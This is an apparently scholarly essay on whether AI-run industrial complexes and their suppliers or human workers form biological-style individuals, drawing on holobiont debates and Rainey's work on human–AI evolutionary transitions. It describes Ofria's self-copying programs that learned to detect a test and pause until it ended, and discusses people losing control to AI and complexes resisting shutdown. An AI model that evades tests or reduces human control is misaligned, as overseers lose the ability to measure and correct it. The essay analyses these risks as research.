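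According to Theis and colleagues, "holobiont" describes a structure, a host plus whatever microbes it has at the time. The microbes can be helpful, harmful or neutral, and the host can inherit them or pick them up. They point out that genes within one genome can also conflict, and nobody concludes that the genome isn't real. They also argue that hosts and microbes can be linked in ways other than inheritance. If a host's genes affect which microbes settle in it, relatives may end up with similar communities, and selection could act on the resulting differences.

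The defenders have made some concessions on inheritance. *The hologenome concept of evolution after 10 years* (2018) reports that some animals have kept the same microbes for thousands of generations, but accepts that these cases can't be generalized.

The structural definition avoids the critics' objections by giving up most of what made the theory interesting. If every host with microbes is a holobiont, calling something a holobiont leaves open whether it is an individual. Gavin Douglas (not the Angela Douglas who wrote with Werren) and Inkpen, in *The holobiont is not a useful model for most host-microbiome interactions* (2026), also find the boundary arbitrary. A microbe that has no effect on a honeybee counts as part of the bee's holobiont because it lives in the bee, while the flowers that feed the bee don't count. They prefer "host and microbiota", which is just as clear and doesn't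 suggest a single entity.

If membership in an industrial complex's holobiont depended on supplying the complex, it would include a firm that waters the plants in the lobby but exclude a neighboring steelworks that supplies nothing, even if the steelworks' demand for gas sometimes forced the complex to shut down its turbines.

*Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* offers a compromise, in which holobionts are units of cooperation but mostly not units of selection. Its best example is a tubeworm that lives near hot vents on the seafloor. As the worm develops, it loses its working gut and comes to depend on bacteria inside its body for energy, yet each new worm has to get its bacteria from its surroundings. Similarly, if a new industrial site finds its own suppliers, that would count against treating the site and its suppliers as a Darwinian individual, but it wouldn't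 prove that they work together badly.

### The song and the singers

W. Ford Doolittle and Austin Booth agree with the critics that most holobionts don't reproduce as units. They propose that what recurs is the process the microbes carry out, whichever species do it. Their slogan is "it's the song, not the singer". Wilson and Barker cite this work as a reason to focus less on the holobiont as a thing and more on "holobiosis" as a process.

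Suppose microbe A produces a chemical that feeds B, and B produces one that feeds C. If B dies out, any other microbe that can live on A's product and feed C can take its place. There is good evidence that microbial communities work like this. In 2011 Catherine Burke and colleagues compared the bacteria on different specimens of one seaweed species, and found that the bacterial species were only about 15 percent similar while the functions of their genes were about 70 percent similar.

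Doolittle and Booth think that these patterns of interaction can evolve by natural selection, because patterns can gain or lose steps and some are easier than others for microbes to take up again. Doolittle has since acknowledged that claims of this kind don't fit the standard recipe for natural selection. They would make sense if biologists counted persistence as well as reproduction in the recipe, treated part-whole relationships as a form of reproduction, or extended the gene's-eye view of evolution associated with Richard Dawkins. The song theory took the last approach.

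The idea fits industry well. A complex always needs someone to purify its water, deliver its gas and clean its wafers, and these jobs continue when one firm replaces another. But the idea doesn't help us show that an operator and its suppliers are one individual. The same pattern of jobs can exist in fifty complexes at once, so identifying the pattern doesn't tell us where any one complex begins or ends.

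### Theseus's fish

The complex may still be a working whole if its parts change but their jobs continue. Queller and Strassmann explore this with a thought experiment that begins with the isopod that replaces a fish's tongue. They then imagine another isopod replacing the fish's eyes, a worm serving as its intestine, and so on until other species have replaced every organ. They call the result Theseus's fish, after the ship whose owners replaced all its parts.

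The mitochondria in animal cells descend from bacteria, so being made of several species may not rule out being an organism. Queller and Strassmann nonetheless conclude that Theseus's fish would be an assemblage of several organisms, each with its own interests, rather than a single organism.

They argue that the ship remains a ship, even with a sail made from a tent, because it has a "re-purposer". People cut the tent to shape because they want it to work with the mast. In nature the only re-purposer is natural selection, which does not aim to make new parts fit with old ones and usually makes them fit only partially.

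The AI operator of an industrial complex could act as its re-purposer. If the operator replaced the cooling pumps with irrigation pumps, it could change the fittings, rewrite the control software and test the pumps until they worked with everything else. It could eventually replace every machine this way and keep the complex working, so in this respect the complex is more like the ship than the fish. That isn't enough to make it an organism, because a ship isn't one either. The parts would also have to keep the complex going, as they do in the single-plan complex.

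Unlike a sail, the firm that makes the pumps can raise its prices, give priority to another customer or stop making spare parts. The comparison with the ship therefore applies to the equipment and software that the operator controls, while independent suppliers are still like the animals in Theseus's fish.

Perhaps the operator could control its suppliers by choosing them carefully. Queller and Strassmann think a large host is unlikely to control its microbes this way, because microbes evolve so much faster than hosts. An AI operator might not have that problem, since it could compare thousands of bids before a supplier had redesigned a single part. But Queller and Strassmann add that a host that succeeded might only turn its microbes into something like slaves or dupes. Likewise, a supplier that accepts terrible terms because it has no other buyer is controlled by the buyer without being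 part of it.

### Three things to measure

An investigator could use purchasing records to see how closely an operator and its suppliers resemble a host and its inherited partners. Three figures would be especially useful:

- *Yearly turnover* is the share of suppliers at the start of the year that have stopped supplying the operator by the end.
- *Outside sales* are the share of the suppliers' total sales that go to other customers. This corresponds roughly to the time that microbes spend outside the host.
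- *Supplier inheritance* is the share of a new site's suppliers that also supply the old site, compared with the same share for a similar site built by an unrelated operator.

The comparison in the third figure is essential because only a few firms make some kinds of equipment, so any two chip factories will share suppliers, just as any two showerheads will share microbes. Biologists use a similar check. Queller and Strassmann describe a zebrafish study that began with a model in which only chance and dispersal determine which microbes live in the gut. The model explained much of the membership at every age, although there was some sign of selectivity in older fish.

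Take an operator with 2,000 suppliers, 20 of which make specialized equipment for it. All the numbers here are invented.

| | All 2,000 suppliers | The 20 specialized suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped supplying during the year | 500 (25%) | 1 (5%) |
| Total sales | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| Sales to this operator | $4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Outside sales | 92% | 30% |
| Also supply the operator's new site | 600 | 18 |
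| Also supply an unrelated operator's new site | 540 | 4 |

Each of the two new sites has 1,000 suppliers. The operator's new site therefore shares 60 percent of its suppliers with the old one, while the unrelated site shares 54 percent. The connection between the operator's two sites accounts for only about 6 percentage points, so the 60 percent figure alone makes inheritance look stronger than it is.

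At 25 percent turnover a year, only about 475 of the original 2,000 suppliers will remain after five years if each is equally likely to leave (2,000 × 0.75⁵). The operator may still have a supplier for every job, as Doolittle and Booth would expect, but most of the suppliers will be new.

The 20 specialized suppliers, by contrast, rarely leave and sell mostly to this operator, and 18 of them supply its new site while only 4 supply the unrelated site. This parallels Douglas and Werren's point that a host can have a few faithful partners within a mostly unfaithful community. Each of the 20 is worth testing separately for dependence and conflict, as in an obligate symbiosis. One supplier passing would not justify including the other 1,980.

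High supplier inheritance can also be misleading. A founding complex might put a list of approved suppliers in each package, so that every new complex bought from the same firms, but this would pass on only the list, not the firms themselves. Similarly, the bobtail squid has ways of recognizing and admitting the right bacteria but has to get them from the sea. To detect co-transmission, an investigator should check whether the suppliers multiply along with the complexes. A supplier shares the complexes' fate if it sets up a new branch with each new complex and has no other customers, but not if it just sends more boxes from its existing warehouse.

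### The complex as an ecological community

Queller and Strassmann, like Douglas and Werren, think that community ecology usually describes a host and its microbes better than the holobiont concept does. Ecologists study which species live in a place, how they got there, how they affect each other and how the mix changes. They can do this for a forest without treating the forest as an organism, even though some of its species help each other.

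If the operator of an industrial complex and its suppliers were a holobiont of the kind that selection acts on, many suppliers should have features that make sense only because they help the complex as a whole. If they are a community, suppliers should mostly suit whoever pays them, and leave when they find better customers. The figures for the 2,000 suppliers fit a community much better.

On the ecological reading, competition also matters, and it can be good for a complex. If three firms sell the same valve, two can increase production when the third has a fire. Cooperation, however, can make a community less stable. Queller and Strassmann cite theoretical work suggesting that partners who help each other can create runaway feedback, though they say it isn't yet clear how well the evidence supports this. In industry, a data center's orders might let a chip factory expand and cut its prices,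 which would lead to more orders. If orders then fell, the loop would reverse and both would shrink.

Today's supply chain and the trading complex are therefore better treated, by default, as ecological communities. The single-plan complex could be both an organism and the center of a community, much as a cow is one animal with a community of microbes in its gut. Its industrial plants could form one organism that buys gas, chemicals and spare parts from a changing set of outside firms.

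## Deciding whether people are part of the individual

Almost any industrial complex built in the near future would stop working if people left it. That doesn't make people part of the complex, just as a horse's need for grass doesn't make grass part of the horse.

### Four roles

People could have four different roles in a complex. The last column gives the observation that would point to each.

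| Role | A living case | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Grass, for a horse | People affect how well the complex does, but they don't build new complexes, and their own fortunes don't depend on this one |
| Outside copying machinery | The cell that makes new viruses | If people stop building, no new complexes appear; the same people would build from a rival's designs just as readily |
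| Partners | Ants and their acacia tree | People and complex each do better because of the other's efforts, but each can have offspring without the other |
| Parts | Mitochondria in a cell | People pass to each new complex along with everything else, and can't have descendants outside it |

Observers can learn the most while a new complex is starting, because they can then see who builds it and where its staff come from. Different people can have different roles. For example, a customer may belong to the environment of a complex while a building contractor is its copying machinery.

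The last row describes parts of a Darwinian individual. An organism needn't reproduce, so people could be parts of an organism without meeting that row's standard. They would instead have to pass Queller and Strassmann's test of high cooperation and very low conflict. Technicians who often strike would fail it, no matter how much the complex depended on them.

### A component made from within

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg (2025) argue that people could become parts of an evolutionary individual that includes AI. They suggest that as people and AI come to depend on each other more, selection could act on the combination. They describe an AI system spread through the world's institutions, which advises people, learns from them and changes its own code in response, but doesn't reproduce. Competition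 and economic pressure could help produce such a system, so nobody would have to design all of it.

Rainey and Hochberg's main comparison is with the merger of two microbes that produced the complex cells of animals and plants. The microbes' relationship was probably loose at first, and perhaps hostile. In the human version they imagine, AI would be the information center that coordinates memory and decisions, while people would supply bodies, energy and reproduction. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, because the microbes came from separate lineages, whereas people make AI, much as they made agriculture and language.

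*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists the early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see: AI already influences whom people choose as partners, which careers they enter and what education they can get. This is good evidence that AI affects human lives, and perhaps how many children people have, but AI could have the same effects if it were only part of people's environment, as roads and cities are.

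*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes what more it would take for people to be part of the individual. In an *autogenic* transition, a lineage produces a new component itself instead of acquiring a partner from outside. Parents then come to pass the component reliably to their offspring, and selection acts on the combination.

Most things that lineages produce never reach that point. A duplicated gene can change how a cell works, but it remains part of the same organism. An earlier draft of Rainey's article points out that beavers have to rebuild their dams, so there is no lineage in which a beaver and its dam together produce another beaver and dam.

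In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancer cells that began in one animal have spread to others as living cells. These transmissible cancers have persisted for many generations, gathering mutations and undergoing natural selection. Rainey cites them as the clearest biological evidence that a new Darwinian population can start inside an existing organism.

Transmissible cancers are a precedent for only half of an autogenic transition, because the cancer escapes from the body and then lives as a parasite. For the other half, Rainey uses laboratory bacteria. Under the right conditions, mutant cells that exploit a simple group can found new groups, as a germ line does. But those mutants are close kin of the cells they exploit, and Rainey still classes the result as a fraternal transition. The closest precedent within cells in the earlier draft was peroxisomes, small compartments that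 cells build and pass on when they divide. Peroxisomes have no DNA and no evolutionary interests of their own. None of these cases involves a product as different from its makers as AI is from people.

### Rainey's three routes

Rainey considers three ways in which people and AI might become one individual, and thinks that two of them could succeed.

**AI that persists without reproducing.** Developers retrain a system and keep the improvements, so it changes over time without having offspring. Today's large language models broadly fit this description. Such a system could affect which people have the most children, but only the people would reproduce. There would be no separate human–AI combinations with parents and offspring, so selection would have no population of combinations to act on. The earlier draft, following Doolittle, adds that persistence alone can't refine a combination's traits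 as reproduction can.

Rainey considers it a borderline case if institutions ensure that people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems. Otherwise, this route changes human evolution without creating a new individual. The worldwide system that Rainey and Hochberg described in 2025 is of this kind, so by Rainey's later standard it would at most be approaching individuality.

If AI systems had descendants that varied and inherited traits, they could begin as partners of people, the way two species do. Each side might come to rely on the other until they reproduced together, which could produce a new individual. Rainey expects the partners to need ways of controlling conflict, as unrelated partners usually do.

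In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) considers AI that children inherit the clearest candidate for an individual that includes people. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and requires parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. The AI would not have to become part of anyone's DNA. Families would differ in their AI as well as their genes, and children would resemble their parents in both. If some pairings of person and AI led to more surviving children than others, selection would act on the pairings. Parents already hand down phones with their apps and data still on them, but they don't do so consistently.

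A law could create an evolutionary individual. Rainey's reason is that a combination has to reproduce before selection can act on it, so selection on the combination can't explain how it first came to reproduce. Something outside the combination may have to make it reproduce at first, which he calls *scaffolding*.

An experiment in the 2023 paper shows how it works. Two strains of one bacterium, identical except that one glowed red and the other green, shared each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, the experimenters picked the 30 wells closest to an even mix, which looks yellow, and started two new wells with samples from each. They discarded the rest. After 35 rounds, the yellow mixtures remained. When the experimenters picked wells at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over every well.

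The bacteria could not reproduce as a pair, so the experimenters used a routine to do it for them. The experiment showed only that this routine works while someone keeps it up. Rainey expects that longer selection would favor bacteria that keep the mix balanced on their own. Computer models support this, since offspring communities in them kept resembling their parents after the outside routine ended.

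Rainey also considers the objection that the same argument applies to hammers, which people also hand down and whose designs also change with use. He replies that AI can learn from its user and respond at once, so people and AI could come to depend on each other much faster. That is a reason to expect a difference in speed, but it doesn't give AI devices a kind of inheritance that hammers lack.

More basically, even if the inheritance route succeeded completely, it wouldn't make people parts of an industrial complex. The new individual would be a person with a personal AI, and it would contain no chip factories or power plants. Data centers would run the AI and copy it for each child, which would make the complex part of the copying machinery for people.

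### Businesses that could reproduce

A business is much more like an industrial complex than a family is. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. This could change if a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions were all held in AI that someone could copy. The copy could start another firm elsewhere and recruit new people, and that firm would resemble the original. Competition might then favor firms that were best at producing others like themselves.

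Thore Schönfeldt, of the University of Vienna, develops this into a proposal in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. The paper is short and theoretical, with no data from real firms, and Schönfeldt calls its results preliminary. Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about how business structures might support such a transition.

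Schönfeldt argues that most organizations rarely reproduce because training people and transferring a structure take a lot of resources. In the organizations Schönfeldt describes, people and AI agents work as colleagues, and the agents learn how the organization works. Copying the agents then copies much of the organization, and managers hire and train people for the remaining jobs. An organization that can't gather enough resources leaves no copies. Once the agents are advanced enough, organizations that include them may outcompete those staffed only by people, and their members may depend on each other more and more.

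An AI-run firm could plausibly copy itself. Restaurant chains already open near-identical branches from manuals, and AI agents could hold far more of a firm's knowledge than a manual does. However, branches controlled by one head office are growth of the same firm, like new trunks on an aspen. The copies would have to run independently to count as offspring.

The weaker step is counting people as part of the new individual. The new firm inherits its AI from the old firm but hires its people from the labor market, much as each young acacia has to attract its own ants. Schönfeldt argues that belonging to a successful organization would raise its members' evolutionary fitness. But human fitness depends on having children, and a job at a thriving firm may raise people's salaries without leading them to have more children. As described, the people would be at most partners of the new individual,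 not parts of it. They could become parts if staff and their descendants moved to each new firm with the AI, but neither Rainey nor Schönfeldt proposes this.

Rainey expects such firms to choose, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. That could happen within a few years, and it needn't affect what employees pass on to their children. People could therefore lose much of their independence at work without becoming parts of anything in the evolutionary sense.

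### Who stays in charge

Rainey's most serious warning is that people might start a transition and end up subordinate in the new individual. The complex cell arose from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy under the nucleus's control. Rainey concludes that evolutionary theory does not guarantee the leading position to the lineage that began the process. Selection acting on the new individual would favor whatever arrangement worked best for that individual, and having created AI would not protect people.

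The history of the mitochondrion supports part of this argument by showing that two partners can both be essential while one has nearly all the control. It is much weaker evidence that founders lose control, because neither of the original microbes made the other, and biologists don't know whether one swallowed its partner or the partner invaded. If the ancestor of the nucleus swallowed the ancestor of the mitochondrion, then the host kept control, which would be a fairly reassuring precedent for people, who are the hosts in this comparison.

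The warning holds without the precedent because it depends only on the claim that selection doesn't favor partners for having been there first. But it doesn't apply until selection acts on people and AI together, and an AI system could take control of a complex long before that happens, or even if it never does.

An investigator could judge whether people are becoming part of the individual by looking at who controls reproduction, since the nucleus now largely controls the copying of mitochondria. The equivalent for people would be if they could no longer decide whether to found new complexes or, far worse, who may have children.

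Rainey and Hochberg differ in tone about how bad this would be. Hochberg says in the Max Planck Institute's summary that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, which led to more complex and stable forms of life. Rainey (2023), in *Max Planck Research*, thinks people today would probably be horrified by it, while people who were already parts would have little awareness of what their ancestors had lost. However, stability is little comfort to the parts. Few people would want their grandchildren to lose their autonomy as mitochondria did, even though mitochondria have done very well as a lineage.

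### Objections

*No combination of people and AI reproduces yet.* Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that his article "does not predict that this will happen". Growing dependence doesn't substitute for reproduction, as Nejad Kourki argues about societies. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) makes a similar argument about thinking. A navigation app can become indispensable and still be an outside aid. Shi ranks human–AI relationships in five levels, from using a tool to forming a single cognitive system, and finds no established case of the highest.

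Another sign that people have become part of the individual would be a physical loss of complexity. According to McShea, whom Nejad Kourki quotes, selection removes complexity from units as they become parts of something larger, as with *Buchnera*'s shrunken genome. McShea finds little evidence of such a loss in people. Someone who relies on AI may forget how to read a map, but this isn't the same kind of loss, because that person's children can still learn.

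*Designers can direct the change.* People write the code, pass the laws and decide what gets copied, and Rainey agrees that the line between design and evolution would be blurred. Design doesn't rule out a new individual, since the experimenters directed the yellow bacteria too. But people could stop the process by repealing the inheritance law, at least until people and AI reproduced together without it.

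Direction can also fail. Rainey's magazine essay describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on small programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed. Ofria wanted to eliminate mutants that multiplied faster than their parents, so he measured each one in a separate test environment. Mutants then evolved that detected the test and paused their growth until it was over. When he varied the test at random, mutants evolved that grew faster only some of the time. These programs were far simpler than today's AI, and the experiment shows only that selection can defeat a rule its designer thought was sound. Müller and colleagues worry that breeding evolvable AI could fail in the same way. The people doing the directing may also have bad aims. Rainey worries about a political party or religious group requiring its followers to use AI trained to serve its goals.

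*Human generations are too slow.* SpaceX's prospectus lists four major versions of Grok in under three years. At that rate, dozens of versions would appear in a human generation of 25 years, so the AI a child received at birth would be obsolete long before the child became a parent. Rainey answers that devices and operating systems can change as long as what the AI has learned about the family is passed on. This might work, but a developer could overwrite the parents' contribution at every upgrade.

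Selection on the combined unit can still work when one partner changes quickly. The red and green bacteria divided many times between rounds, and selection on the wells still kept the mixture even. The problem is that selection needs many rounds. The experiment's 35 rounds took 70 days, while 35 human generations would take almost 900 years, and someone would have to enforce the inheritance rule for much of that time. This is a strong objection to Rainey's 2023 claim that such transitions are "imminently realizable". The rule could start soon, but people and AI would take centuries to adapt to each other through selection on human families. Businesses could reproduce much faster, but only because they would hire people instead of inheriting them.

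### People in the four versions

Today's supply chain isn't an individual, so people can't be parts of one. Instead, people copy the smaller things in it that do have successors, such as AI models and chip designs. Engineers choose which of these to copy, and they can move to a competitor and copy its designs instead.

In the *trading complex*, the owners have that role for the AI systems that run their plants, because they replace unprofitable systems with copies of profitable ones. Technicians are closer to partners, since they keep a plant running and it pays them, but either side can end the arrangement. Customers are part of the environment.

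The *single-plan complex* founds no others, so people have no role in its reproduction and could only be parts of it as an organism. If machines did all the repairs, people would be part of its environment. If the complex employed technicians, an investigator could include them when scoring cooperation and conflict, and see what happened during a wage dispute. Technicians who stopped work until the complex raised their pay would be partners with their own interests. Technicians would have a better claim to be parts if they had trained for that complex alone, it provided for them in return, and serious disputes almost never occurred.

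The answer varies most for the *founding complex*. Its package, as defined, doesn't include people. If machines do all the building, people are part of the environment, even if a human board decides which complexes may send packages. Farmers likewise aren't part of the wheat they breed. If the complex instead sent only its files to a contractor, the contractor's workers would be part of the copying machinery.

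Suppose 200 technicians and their families travel with each package, and some of their children leave with the next one. These people would be partners as long as they could quit and raise families elsewhere. They would count as parts in the evolutionary sense only if they could not have descendants outside the complexes.

| Version | Most likely role | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's supply chain | Copying machinery for models and designs | There is no individual to be part of |
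| Trading complex | Copying machinery (owners) and partners (technicians) | There is no individual to be part of |
| Single-plan complex | Environment, or partners if it employs technicians | Very low conflict could make them parts of an organism |
| Founding complex | Environment | Building it, traveling with it, or being unable to leave |

In 2023, Rainey considered something close to that last case, with human groups and no AI. In his scenario, a government could assign people to groups, forbid them to move or to have children with outsiders, and make successful groups split in two. He concluded that the groups would never come to reproduce this way by themselves, because people would have strong reasons to break such burdensome rules, and that only harsh enforcement from outside could maintain the arrangement. In a founding complex, the AI that ran the plants could enforce the rules.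 The rules would then come from inside the complex, and each package could carry them to the next complex.

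## What to conclude when the criteria disagree

The single-plan complex is the hardest of the four versions to classify, because it is an organism by some criteria and not an individual at all by others. It repairs and enlarges itself, and in the scored example its plants cooperated a lot with very little conflict. But it founds no other complexes, so it has no offspring for natural selection to act on.

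### The metabolic view

On the metabolic view, something is an organism because it keeps itself going, whether or not it reproduces. Godfrey-Smith works within this view in *Individuals*. Dupré and fellow philosopher of biology Maureen O'Malley proposed a version of it in 2009.

Godfrey-Smith uses partnerships like the bobtail squid and its bacteria to answer the objection that organisms come from evolution and so must all be able to reproduce. The squid and its bacteria may form one organism, although the pair has no line of descent of its own. A great many animals pick up microbes from their surroundings, so a typical organism may not reproduce as a whole. The single-plan complex would also be an organism that does not reproduce, but it would presumably arise by design rather than through such a partnership.

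The complex fits the definition fairly well. Its plants are diverse, they draw energy from outside, and they replace worn-out chips with ones the complex makes. Colossus doesn't fit, because its chips come from other companies' factories and people do most of the repairs. Working for customers as well wouldn't count much against a single-plan complex. A dairy cow's organs keep her alive even though she gives far more milk than a calf needs.

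It is harder to say where such an organism would end, and the same problem arose when we used dependence to set the boundary of Colossus. Godfrey-Smith points out that people need oxygen from plants and algae, but it would be odd to count all of them as one organism with us. He suggests that life may be a more spread-out activity than we usually think, with contributors mattering less the more distant they are. He also notes that in a collection as large as the Earth, the parts have no reason to cooperate and many chances to exploit each other.

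A workable rule for an industrial complex would be to count as part of it only what it both needs and keeps in repair. This includes the chip factory but excludes the gas field, which another company maintains.

Some theorists set a stricter standard. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, require *autopoiesis*, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. It means that a network of processes produces, from raw matter, the components that carry out those processes. A system that maintains itself using ready-made parts and a control system designed by someone else doesn't qualify. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) applies a related idea from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen as an all-or-nothing test. A complex that bought one essential lithography machine would fail that test, even if it made everything else. This may be too strict, since many of an animal's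 enzymes won't work without vitamins that the animal can't make.

### The immunological criterion

The philosopher Thomas Pradeu proposes a sharper boundary. *Individuals* reports his argument that immune responses can show where an organism begins and ends. An animal's immune system attacks some of what it meets and tolerates the rest, so gut bacteria that it tolerates can belong to the organism.

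A marine animal called *Botryllus schlosseri* shows how such a boundary works. It spreads in colonies over rocks, where neighboring colonies often meet. According to *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, either the colonies fuse and share a circulatory system, or an inflammatory reaction destroys the connecting blood vessels and scar tissue forms between them. Biologists think this rejection protects a colony from cheaters that would take more than their share of the offspring.

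Security and fault detection do similar work in industry. Locks and passwords keep outsiders out, network monitoring looks for intruders, and other software takes failing servers out of service. An investigator could test for a boundary with a kind of transplant, moving a server from one campus of a single-plan complex to another, then trying the same with a server from a different complex. If the network accepts the first and isolates the second, all the campuses are behind one boundary. In a trading complex, each plant would probably isolate the others' equipment, which would suggest several individuals.

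The comparison fails in three ways. First, security systems admit many things that aren't parts of the complex. A customer with a valid password can run programs in a data center without being part of it, just as a hotel guest isn't part of the hotel. Second, most of a complex, such as its concrete floors, never goes through such a check. Third, a company can hire outsiders to run its security. If one security firm protects 300 businesses with the same software, they don't become a single organism that splits into 300 when the contract ends.

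Security is good evidence of where a complex already separates itself from others, but it can't define membership by itself. The evidence is stronger if the complex runs its own security, as an animal does, and if the same security system finds faults in the complex's parts. A copy of the AI model with faulty behavior would still have a valid password, so a system that only checked passwords would miss it.

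### Clarke's single account

Clarke thinks the many criteria can be brought under one functional account. On this account, an individual is anything whose mechanisms, whatever they are, enable it to undergo natural selection as a unit. These mechanisms must both police its parts and demarcate it from other wholes. Immune systems police when they destroy mutant cells, and demarcate when they keep two *Botryllus* colonies apart.

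In the 2016 paper on levels of selection, Clarke considers three ways to connect individuality with selection:

- *Selection happening now.* This makes individuality depend on luck. If every horse in a herd happened to leave two foals, there would be no selection in that generation, and the horses would stop being individuals.
- *Selection in the past.* This helps explain how existing traits arose, but a unit that selection shaped long ago may not be open to selection in future.
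- *The capacity for selection.* This supports predictions, and biologists can infer it from mechanisms such as a germ line even when no selection is taking place.

Clarke chooses the third option, which has an awkward result for mules. Mules have the same individuating mechanisms as other mammals but are almost always sterile. Clarke accepts that these mechanisms fail to give a mule the required capacity.

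For the single-plan complex, the answer depends on whether it *can't* found other complexes or just doesn't, which its definition leaves open. If it can't, it is like a mule. If it has a working launch yard that it has never used, it is more like a horse that has had no foals, and it could be an individual to some degree. Two complexes could therefore run identically for a century and get different verdicts.

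*The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* discusses whether the whole Earth is an organism, which is an even closer comparison. Clarke says the Earth might qualify if policing were enough, but it probably fails on demarcation because it doesn't belong to the right kind of population. A single-plan complex without a launch yard fails for the same reason.

In *The Units of Life*, Clarke (2025) argues that dividing the living world into separate units is an idealization with practical and theoretical uses. According to Dupré's review, the central capacity in the book is "evolutionary potential", the ability to found a new evolving lineage. This ability comes in degrees. A "Goldilocks" individual would have perfect policing and demarcation, and sexually reproducing animals sometimes come close.

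The book also considers metabolic and immunological individuals, and finds some merit in both. Clarke objects that the metabolic view "will not deliver precision about boundaries or counting". She cautiously ranks the evolutionary concept above the rest because scientists can use it for a wider variety of purposes. Dupré replies that evolution has little immediate bearing on most biological research, including much of physiology and molecular biology. His reply has some force here, because an engineer keeping a complex running has more in common with a physiologist than with an evolutionary biologist.

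### Separate categories and pluralism

Godfrey-Smith treats organisms and Darwinian individuals as separate but overlapping categories, so he doesn't need a single ranking. Sterner (2015), in *Pathways to pluralism about biological individuality*, explains that Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes *minimal* Darwinian individuals, which just meet the basic conditions for selection, from *paradigm* ones, whose populations can evolve complex adaptations. In a paradigm case, one member's reproductive success comes partly at the expense of others, similar members have similar fitness, and success depends more on inherited traits than on circumstances. A founding complex that did well only because its site had cheap electricity would fall short on the last point.

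The single-plan complex isn't even a minimal Darwinian individual, but it could still be an organism.

Sterner argues that no single account can do everything biologists want from the concept, and lists four jobs for it:

1. Sorting living things into sensible categories.
2. Choosing the right evolutionary model.
3. Making fair comparisons. For example, a biologist comparing lifespans has to decide whether to record the life of one coral polyp or of the whole colony.
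4. Explaining how new levels of individual evolve.

The third job has an industrial version. A complex whose campuses each last 40 years might itself last 400 if it keeps replacing them. Comparing that figure with the lifespan of a rival's single factory would be like comparing the lifespan of a coral colony with that of one polyp.

Sterner also finds a practical problem in Clarke's account. Suppose a parasite lives among a clump of genetically identical cells. Counting it as a member introduces competition within the group and lowers the group's individuality, while leaving it out makes it part of the environment. Clarke leaves open whether an individuating mechanism has to be inside the individual, so finding the mechanism may not settle what belongs to the individual. One could compare every possible grouping and choose the one with the most individuality, but there may be far too many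 to check. For an operator with 20 specialized suppliers, there are 2²⁰ possible groupings that include the operator, which is more than a million.

Godfrey-Smith's three marks are easier to use, but Sterner thinks Godfrey-Smith doesn't explain why only those three matter. Sterner therefore recommends keeping several accounts and stating the purpose of each. For example, a biologist measuring what horses and donkeys lose by crossbreeding has to count the mules, even though mules have no evolutionary future.

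| | Is the single-plan complex an individual? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic view | Probably, as an organism | Relying on outsiders for repairs |
| Immunological criterion | Probably, if one security system covers its plants | Plants that treat each other as outsiders |
| Clarke | No, if it can't found others | A working launch yard, even an unused one |
| Godfrey-Smith | Perhaps an organism, but not a Darwinian individual | Founding other complexes |
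| Sterner | It depends on the purpose | A different purpose |

Clarke calls some of her opponents "lazy pluralists" who would accept any number of concepts and never tidy them up. Dupré, often considered an extreme pluralist, says he knows of nobody who holds that view. Sterner doesn't hold it either, and considers an account worth keeping only if it does one of the jobs well.

It seems best to use separate categories for the single-plan complex and call it an organism but not a Darwinian individual. An engineer and an evolutionary biologist can each learn what they need from that description, whereas a single yes or no would mislead one of them.

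### Predicting how complexes will change

Clarke's account is the most useful for predictions about evolution. Single-plan complexes have no offspring, so natural selection among them gives no reason to expect that they will become better at spreading and at resisting shutdown. A forecaster might expect this after assuming that they are Darwinian individuals. A complex could still change in these ways, but the cause would be its plan, its owners' decisions or selection among the AI models inside it, so the forecaster should study those instead.

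Choosing the wrong level can produce large errors. In the earlier example with two complexes, the share of agents doing upkeep rose from 50 to 60 percent. A forecaster who ignored selection within the complexes would have predicted 65 percent, and one who ignored the difference between the complexes would have predicted 45 percent, a fall instead of a rise. Clarke advises including every level with more than a negligible capacity for selection. Leaving out a weak level usually causes less error than leaving out a strong one, and how much error to accept is a practical choice.

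### Saying what was damaged or destroyed

Suppose a single-plan complex has five campuses and a fire destroys one. If the complex is an organism, it is injured but alive. If each campus is an individual, one is dead and the other four have lost a partner. Which description is right matters to anyone asking whether the complex can recover, though an insurer wouldn't need to settle it, since the contract determines who gets paid.

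The metabolic view is especially helpful here because it focuses on upkeep, and the most serious damage to a complex may not show in its output at first. A complex that permanently lost its only chip factory might produce as much as ever the next day, but it could no longer replace its chips and would run down over some years.

The case is less clear if the complex shuts down for six months and then restarts. Bekkers and Ciaunica contrast computer hardware, which just stops running programs when the power goes off, with an organism, whose structure starts to decay as soon as its metabolism stops. The contrast isn't perfect, because some microscopic animals can dry out, show no detectable metabolism for years, and revive in water. A complex that restarted with its industrial plants intact could reasonably count as the same one.

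Replacing the AI model is another difficult case. On the metabolic view, the complex survives if upkeep continues throughout the change. Someone who identified the complex with its model weights would say it no longer existed. Clarke's 2013 account is about what makes something an individual, not when it is the same individual as before, so it isn't meant to settle this. Clarke refers readers to Pradeu for an account of identity over time.

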